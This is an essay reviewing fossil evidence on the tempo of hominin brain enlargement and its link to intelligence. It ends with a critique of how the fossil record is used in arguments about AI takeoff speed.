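Stasis dominates when the skulls aren't grouped into time slices, while a single straight line through all 233 skulls shows only an increase. The results differ because skulls of nearly the same age often vary a good deal in volume, partly from differences between individuals and partly from errors in the volumes and dates. Narrow slices preserve this variation, so the series looks like noise around a level, while wide slices average it out and leave the long-term rise.

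Dating errors are a good reason to distrust the 50,000-year slices, but not the 200,000-year ones. The two increases therefore seem better supported than the two periods of stasis, which could have been random change. At all three slice widths, change was more directional between 2.0 and 1.5 Ma and after 0.7 Ma than at other times.

However, his tests probably overstate statistical significance. A run of five slices provides ten pairs to compare, and his method treats these as ten separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same five averages. He also smoothed the 100,000-year series by averaging each slice with its neighbours, which he acknowledges makes change look more directional.

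### Tests on family trees

A time series does not account for which species descended from which. Other researchers place the species on a family tree, which allows for side branches and for the resemblance between close relatives. They can also use the tree to test whether brains grew when lineages split.

In *Multiple Components of Phylogenetic Non-stationarity in the Evolution of Brain Size* (2019), Diniz-Filho, Jardim and colleagues repeated Mark Pagel's 2002 analysis. Pagel had found gradual growth that accelerated towards the present. One of his models has a parameter called kappa. When kappa is 1, change accumulates in proportion to the time along each branch, and when it is 0, all change happens at the splits.

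The new study used 21 species and 1,000 versions of the tree, and it broadly confirmed Pagel's result, including the acceleration. In about 11 per cent of the runs, the team also detected abrupt shifts, one near the origin of the group that includes *H. heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and *H. sapiens*, and the other on the line to *H. floresiensis*. Because so few runs showed them, these shifts are weak evidence for steps.

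Gómez-Robles, Smaers and colleagues (2017), in *Brain enlargement and dental reduction were not linked in hominin evolution*, compared how fast brains and teeth evolved on different branches. According to George Washington University's *New study finds evolution of brain and tooth size were not linked* (2017), they checked the differences between eight species against simulations in which every branch evolved at the same rate. The back teeth fitted a fairly constant, neutral rate, meaning one that random drift could produce. The rate for brain size varied too much between branches to fit a neutral model, with rapid pulses on the branches leading to later *Homo*.

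Gómez-Robles said in Archaeology's *Study Fails to Find Link in Brain and Tooth Size* (2017) that brains enlarged fastest on the branch before *H. erectus* split from the line leading to Neanderthals and living people. This was roughly the time of Gingerich's first increase. But the analysis compares only the two ends of a branch, so it can't show whether the growth between them was steady or sudden.

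Püschel and colleagues used individual skulls as well as an evolutionary tree, which let them separate growth within species from differences between species. They split the date of each of their 285 skulls into two numbers: the average date of the species and the skull's difference from that average. They did the same for body weight. They then estimated how brain volume depended on all four numbers, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 trees and 1,000 versions of the data, with different dates, body weights and disputed species names.

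Within a species, later skulls had larger brains than earlier ones. Between species, brain volume depended on body weight. After accounting for body weight, neither the date of a species nor the number of splits in its ancestry made a significant difference. The number of splits should have made a difference if brains had grown mainly when new species formed. Undiscovered species weaken this test, because each one is a split missing from the tree.

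The slopes were shallow in early species such as *A. africanus*, steeper in later ones, and steepest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' slope and its date was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals. Only eight species had more than ten skulls, so many of the slopes are uncertain. The acceleration may also be exaggerated because the later species covered shorter periods, and Gingerich's comparisons show that calculated rates of change tend to be higher over shorter intervals.

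Body weight is another possible problem. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no weight estimate of their own, so the team gave each one a random weight from the range for its species or, in species with larger samples, from skeletons of similar date and region. Because a random weight doesn't reflect whether the individual was large or small, it could hide a real link between brain and body size within a species. If bodies also got larger over a species' lifetime, some brain growth that came with larger bodies might then appear in the model as an effect of time.

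The team's second method estimated the missing weights from the family tree and gave much the same results, but these weights weren't measurements of the individuals either. Living primates provide better support: in macaques, baboons, apes and people, brain size and body weight correlate only weakly within a species, even in very large samples. One would therefore expect to find no link in the fossils, even without the random weights.

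### Neutral change in skull form

*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, July 2026) compared six evolutionary models and found the most support for stasis and an unbiased random walk, which appears to contradict the idea that selection steadily enlarged the brain. The University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026) describes the sample as 87 fossils, but Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Large Brain and Small Face* (2026) divides it into 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones.

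Hubbe and Harvati modeled the form of the skull, using the three-dimensional positions of landmarks on the braincase and face, and did not measure endocranial volume. Form and volume can change at different times. Gómez-Robles and colleagues found that the size of the endocast evolved unusually fast long before its shape did. A long stasis in skull form is therefore compatible with a growing brain.

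The data also limit what the test can detect. Hubbe and Harvati sorted the skulls into eight groups and arranged these in two lineages, one ending in *H. sapiens* and the other in Neanderthals. Each lineage has at most seven points in time, which makes a weak upward trend hard to tell from a random walk. The series begins with early *Homo*, so it excludes the change from *Australopithecus*.

They conclude that gradual directional selection played a limited role and that stabilising selection, which removes individuals far from the average, played a large one. They think skulls changed mainly when something relaxed the limits on them, and suggest that tools and other cultural innovations did this by helping people meet the energy needs of larger brains. The models don't test that explanation, but it would fit a history of long pauses and occasional rapid growth.

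### Why the answers differ

Püschel and colleagues present their result as evidence against both meanings of "punctuated". It is good evidence that brains did not grow mainly when new species arose, but much weaker evidence against bursts in time, because their model fits one straight line to each species. If *H. erectus* brains had grown for 300,000 years and then stayed the same size for the rest of the species' history, the line would still slope upwards. Gingerich's two increases could therefore have happened within species, in which case both studies would be right.

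Du and colleagues disagree more directly with Gingerich, since both studied absolute volume over time and used many of the same skulls. One reason is that Du and colleagues included *Paranthropus*. Suppose a time slice contains four early African *H. erectus* skulls averaging 825 cc and four *Paranthropus* skulls averaging 500 cc, for an overall average of about 660 cc. If *Paranthropus* then dies out, the average rises 25 per cent to 825 cc, even though *H. erectus* brains have not grown. *Paranthropus* disappeared at about 1.4 Ma, early in Gingerich's second period of stasis, so its extinction raised the average for all hominins while volumes in his single lineage were barely changing.

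The two studies also cover different periods. Du and colleagues stopped at 0.5 Ma, which leaves out most of Gingerich's second increase. Their series was therefore unlikely to show a long pause followed by a second rise, even if one of their models had allowed for it.

These differences don't fully explain the disagreement about the period from 1.1 to 0.8 Ma. Du and colleagues found that growth within lineages was the main source of the increase in this period, whereas Gingerich found stasis. His second increase could have begun as early as 1.1 Ma, because the boundary is blurred. The skulls from this period are also few and vary widely, so neither result is strong enough to rule out the other.

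The results also depend on whether a study measures absolute brain size or brain size relative to body weight. Heavier bodies probably account for much of the brain growth around 2 Ma but little of the later growth, so correcting for body weight should shrink Gingerich's first increase. This may be why Püschel and colleagues, who corrected for weight, found the fastest growth in the latest species, while Gómez-Robles and colleagues found it on a much older branch.

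## What brain volume shows about how fast intelligence arose

Gingerich fitted a straight line to the logarithms of his 233 skull volumes, and its slope is 0.416 per million years. Brain volume therefore grew an average of about 52 per cent per million years (e^0.416 ≈ 1.52). At that rate, it doubles in about 1.7 million years (ln 2 ÷ 0.416). A million years contains 40,000 generations of 25 years, so brain volume grew about 0.001 per cent per generation. In a brain of 1,000 cc, that is a cube of tissue about 2 millimetres across.

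The average covers slow and fast periods, but even the fast periods were slow on a human timescale. If volume rose from about 1,000 cc 700,000 years ago to 1,450 cc by 10,000 years ago, roughly Gingerich's second increase, it grew by about 70 per cent per million years. At that rate, doubling would have taken 1.3 million years.

Evolution can go much faster than the brain enlargement in the fossil record. To compare brains with other traits, Gingerich expressed the change in standard deviations, each about 10 per cent of human brain volume. The fitted line rises by 13.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, or about 0.0001 per generation. The median of 814 rates from field studies of living species is 0.15 per generation, more than a thousand times higher. If brain volume had changed at that rate, always in the same direction, the whole increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations,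 or about 2,200 years.

Natural populations don't sustain such a pace, because the change in one generation often cancels the change in the one before. The one-generation rate for the fossils also depends on how one analyzes them. The rate for ungrouped skulls is 0.15, the same as in the field studies, but differences between individuals and errors in the volumes probably inflate it. Grouping the skulls into 100,000-year slices and smoothing the series lowers the rate to 0.003. Even at that rate, uninterrupted growth would have produced a human-sized brain in about 100,000 years. It actually took three million, so something other than how fast brain size can evolve seems to have limited the growth. Perhaps the benefits of a larger brain usually didn't outweigh the drawbacks.

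### Compared with other primates

Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, modelled how brain volume depends on body weight in more than 200 living primate species, allowing for how closely the species are related. They left all hominins out of the model, then used it to predict each hominin's brain volume from its body weight and its place on the family tree.

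| Species | Actual volume (cc) | Predicted volume (cc) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 458 | 289 | 59% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 464 | 295 | 57% |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 481 | 319 | 51% |
| *Paranthropus robustus* | 563 | 308 | 83% |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 307 | 98% |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | 726 | 410 | 77% |
| *Homo erectus* | 969 | 438 | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 1,426 | 474 | 201% |
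| *Homo sapiens* | 1,478 | 438 | 238% |

On this model, an ordinary primate with a human's body weight would have a brain about as big as that of *Australopithecus*. An earlier study by Azevedo and colleagues had found the human brain only 10 per cent heavier than expected. Miller and colleagues attribute that result to the study's method, which ignored the evolutionary relationships between species and included humans when calculating the expected brain weight, pulling it towards the human value.

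*Australopithecus* already had a brain about 1.6 times the volume predicted from its body weight, and *H. sapiens* has one 3.4 times the predicted volume. Relative to body weight, brains grew about 2.1-fold in a little over three million years, or roughly 25 per cent per million years, half the rate for absolute volume. The estimates for the species in between are less reliable because the body weights for *H. habilis*, *H. rudolfensis* and *P. robustus* are based on two individuals each, and the one for *P. boisei* on a single individual.

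Miller and colleagues also tested whether this excess grew faster towards the present. They compared four models using a score on which lower is better. A model with a steady upward trend scored −17.6, one with acceleration but no trend −21.9, and one with both −23.4. These scores are fairly good evidence for acceleration, although they are based on only nine species averages. The last two scores are too close to show that adding a trend improves the model.

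None of these tests shows that brains grew unusually fast on the human branch. The predictions show how far hominins ended up from other primates, and the acceleration test compares hominins only with one another. Miller and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Montgomery and colleagues that did compare rates. It found that the absolute change in human brain mass was exceptional but the rate of change relative to body size was not. The human brain may be so large because it kept enlarging over such a long period of evolution.

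### From volume to ability

Even a precise rate of brain enlargement would not show how fast intelligence increased. Cofran and colleagues review mixed evidence from living primates on how brain size relates to intelligence. In several comparisons, absolute brain size predicted performance on problem-solving tests better than relative brain size did. But lemurs have done as well on many tasks as monkeys and apes with larger brains, and it is unclear how much of an animal's ability such tests measure.

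Abilities might depend more on which parts of the brain grew. Evidence from Miller and colleagues suggests that hominin brains mostly grew as a whole, although many researchers have assumed that human evolution mainly enlarged the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles sight, language and conscious decisions. They found that the human neocortex is about as large as one would expect from the rest of the brain. Its share of the brain rose once, long before hominins, in the common ancestor of tarsiers, monkeys and apes. The share of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, rose in the ancestors of living apes.

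The brain's wiring could still have changed as the brain grew. Deep structures leave no trace in a fossil, but folds on the brain's surface sometimes leave faint imprints in the skull. The most disputed imprints lie low on the side of the frontal lobe, around Broca's area, which is active when people speak and when they make stone tools. Apes usually have a groove there called the fronto-orbital sulcus. In humans the surrounding areas have expanded and shifted, and this groove is gone.

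Ponce de León, Bienvenu and colleagues (2021), in *The primitive brain of early Homo*, compared endocasts from Africa, Southeast Asia and Dmanisi in Georgia. The earliest African *Homo* and the Dmanisi people still had frontal lobes organised like those of great apes. African *Homo* younger than 1.5 million years and all the Southeast Asian *H. erectus* had a more human-like arrangement, which had probably evolved by 1.7 to 1.5 million years ago. Beaudet and de Jager (2023), in *Broca's area, variation and taxic diversity in early Homo from Koobi Fora*, found the same ape-like pattern in a well-preserved Kenyan endocast from about 1.9 million years ago. If these readings are right, *Homo* existed for hundreds of thousands of years, and spread beyond Africa, before its frontal lobes changed.

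The readings depend on knowing what an ape's endocast looks like, and apes vary. *Atlas of cortical sulcal imprints on Pan endocasts* (De Jager, Gilissen and colleagues, 2026) maps the imprints in 21 chimpanzee and bonobo skulls and identifies the fronto-orbital sulcus on 95 per cent of right sides but only 81 per cent of left sides. A single fossil without the imprint could therefore still have held an ape-like brain. The pattern across many fossils is stronger evidence, particularly since it follows the fossils' dates.

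Falk (2014), in *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts*, argued instead that *Australopithecus* already had a partly human-like frontal lobe, because its endocasts show a clear middle frontal sulcus, a groove further up the lobe. In the atlas, however, De Jager and colleagues found a groove of that name on nearly 90 per cent of their chimpanzee and bonobo endocasts. Unless the two studies apply the name to different grooves, its presence in *Australopithecus* is weak evidence of a change towards the human form.

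Researchers can also estimate the size of brain regions that leave no clear imprint. *Early humans and computational paleoneurology* (Bruner, 2026) describes a study by Amano and colleagues, including Bruner. The team modelled how 39 brain regions vary in living people, chimpanzees and macaques, then used the model to divide fossil endocasts into the same regions. The back of the cerebellum and areas where the temporal and parietal lobes meet seem to have expanded between *Australopithecus* and early African *H. erectus*. The team found no major change in the frontal lobe, and the brains of *H. habilis* looked more like those of *Australopithecus* than those of humans.

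This need not contradict Ponce de León and colleagues, because folds can shift without the lobe taking up more of the brain. But the method can only describe a fossil brain in terms of living ones, so it would miss proportions that no living species has. It is also uncertain how differences in proportions affect ability. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* compared brain scans from the United States and China. In 9 of 13 regions, the two populations differed by more than researchers had inferred between Neanderthals and early *H. sapiens*, yet few people would infer from this that Americans and Chinese differ in intelligence.

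### The case of *Homo naledi*

*Homo naledi* offers the best chance to separate brain size from brain organisation, because it had an *Australopithecus*-sized brain only about 300,000 years ago. Cofran and colleagues reconstructed the endocast of its most complete skull. More than a third of their 935 measuring points fell on missing bone, so they filled the gaps fifteen times, each time using a different fossil or average as the guide. The differences among the fifteen reconstructions were smaller than those between the endocasts of almost any two living people.

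The researchers expected the brain shape of *Homo naledi* to match early *Homo*, but it was closest to Indonesian *H. erectus*, whose brains were 30 to 80 per cent larger. The lower side of the frontal lobe was relatively wide, and its folds were arranged much like those of humans. Hurst, Holloway and colleagues (2024), in *The endocast morphology of LES1, Homo naledi*, had reached a similar result for the frontal lobe using different measurements, but Hurst and Hawks worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

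Cofran and colleagues acknowledge that the wide frontal region may instead reflect how the brain sat above the eye sockets. A 1.5-million-year-old *H. erectus* skull from Ethiopia, also about 600 cc, has a similar shape, so the width might simply be typical of small brains. The folds are better evidence of a change in the brain itself. The brain was not human-like in other respects. Its cerebrum, the large upper part, was small relative to its cerebellum, as in most other fossil hominins.

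The behaviour of *H. naledi* is more contentious. The bones lay in chambers 30 metres underground, without natural light and more than 80 metres from today's entrances. Cofran and colleagues think the geology shows that *H. naledi* brought its dead there, probably repeatedly. A larger team led by Lee Berger, which includes Hawks, has argued that the species also buried some of them in small pits. These would be the earliest known burials, but several archaeologists reject the claim.

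Some of the resistance to the idea that *H. naledi* put its dead in the cave comes from its small brain. That reasoning is circular when the question is what small brains can do, so the case has to rest on the sediments and the position of the bones. Even if *H. naledi* did put its dead there, that would not show that it thought like a human, because many animals respond to their dead in some way. The inner structure of its finger bones suggests that it regularly made and used stone tools, but the cave has yielded no clear stone tool industry, and Cofran and colleagues consider it premature to credit the species with the more advanced tools that appeared in Africa around this time.

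### Tools before growth, culture after it

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, date to about 3.3 Ma. Hominin brains at that time averaged about 450 cc and stayed near that size for another million years. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* treats such tool use as a cognitive advance that came before any major change in brain size. The Dmanisi people had larger brains, averaging 640 cc, but their frontal lobes were still ape-like. According to the University of Zurich's *Modern Human Brain Originated in Africa Around 1.7 Million Years Ago*, they made many tools, adapted to the conditions of Eurasia, exploited animal food and cared for group members who needed help.

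African stone tools became more varied and complex around 1.7 Ma, about when the frontal lobes changed. The Zurich team thinks that biology and culture drove each other and that early language probably developed then too. The similar dates suggest a link, but they can't show which change came first, and fossils don't preserve language. Gingerich found no simple explanation for any of his own turning points when he compared them with the records of climate, animal life and hominin behaviour.

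The mismatch is plainer at the recent end of the record. Brain volume had reached the modern range by about 300,000 years ago, but brain shape kept changing. De Sousa and colleagues report that only fossils younger than 35,000 years fall within the range of living people. Farming, cities and writing appeared in roughly the last 12,000 years, while volumes were level or falling. Large brains may have been necessary for them, but growth in volume can't explain when they appeared. People also accumulate knowledge across generations, so a population can become far more capable while its members' brains stay the same.

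### The fossil record in arguments about AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence use human evolution to judge how quickly machines could improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether an AI that redesigned itself would keep gaining from each improvement or run into diminishing returns. He argues that hominin evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns, since successive improvements to the brain did not each take ten times as long as the last. Natural selection is also very inefficient, because it works through random changes and without foresight. He reasons that if steady selection could keep improving hominin brains, researchers who became better at improving themselves should progress explosively.

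Yudkowsky notes that brain size and general intelligence correlate at only about 0.3 in living people, and that many factors, such as childhood nutrition, could confound the correlation. He attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better "cognitive algorithms", the ways the brain processes information, rather than to brain volume. He adds that the evolutionary path to humans would have been much shorter if making *Australopithecus* brains four times larger had been enough.

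As far as volume goes, the fossils support his claim about timing. Average brain volume rose by about 360 cc from *A. africanus* to early African *H. erectus*, and by another 400 cc from there to *H. heidelbergensis*, with each rise taking roughly a million years. Volumes have levelled off or fallen in the last 10,000 years or so, but food or childbirth, for instance, could limit brain size without limiting intelligence.

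His assumption of steady selection is harder to defend. The time between improvements shows how difficult they were only if selection was equally strong throughout. The calculation by Du and colleagues suggests that selection was weak, intermittent or offset by the drawbacks of larger brains. If selection became stronger over time, brains could have grown at a steady or rising pace while each gain became harder to achieve. Skull volumes can't distinguish this from a case in which every gain was equally hard.

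The evidence gives more support to the remark about scaling up *Australopithecus*. Brain size could apparently have tripled in far less than three million years, and the frontal folds seem to have changed partly independently of size. But this does not show that a lack of better algorithms delayed brain growth, because a shortage of food or helpers could have delayed it just as well. Cofran and colleagues cite an estimate that ape mothers cannot feed young with brains above about 700 cc without help from others.

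*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises a related argument that ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees gave rise, in a geologically short time, to a species with language, art and science that came to dominate the world, so AI might make a similar leap. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this argument in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), replying that evolution selects for fitness, not intelligence. Selection on chimpanzees did not mainly favour technology or the accumulation of culture, so fairly simple changes might make them much better at both. Once evolution began to favour such abilities, progress could have been continuous. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so he expects weaker but already useful systems to come before the most powerful ones. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and notes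 that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

The fossils contradict any version of the leap that depends on a sudden jump from ape-sized to human-sized brains. Growth took some two million years, and there are many skulls of intermediate size. The long flat period before it fits Christiano's idea that selection changed, but it would also fit a change in diet that provided enough energy for large brains. The early stone tools count slightly against his idea, because if selection for technology began when hominins started making them, brain volume didn't start to grow until about a million years later.

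Language, or how well people learned from one another, could have changed suddenly without a change in brain volume, and skull measurements would not show it. These measurements also cannot settle a point raised in a discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture*. One commenter thought it likely that such simple changes existed, but argued that the forecast for AI depends on whether human engineers, unlike evolution, would find them early.
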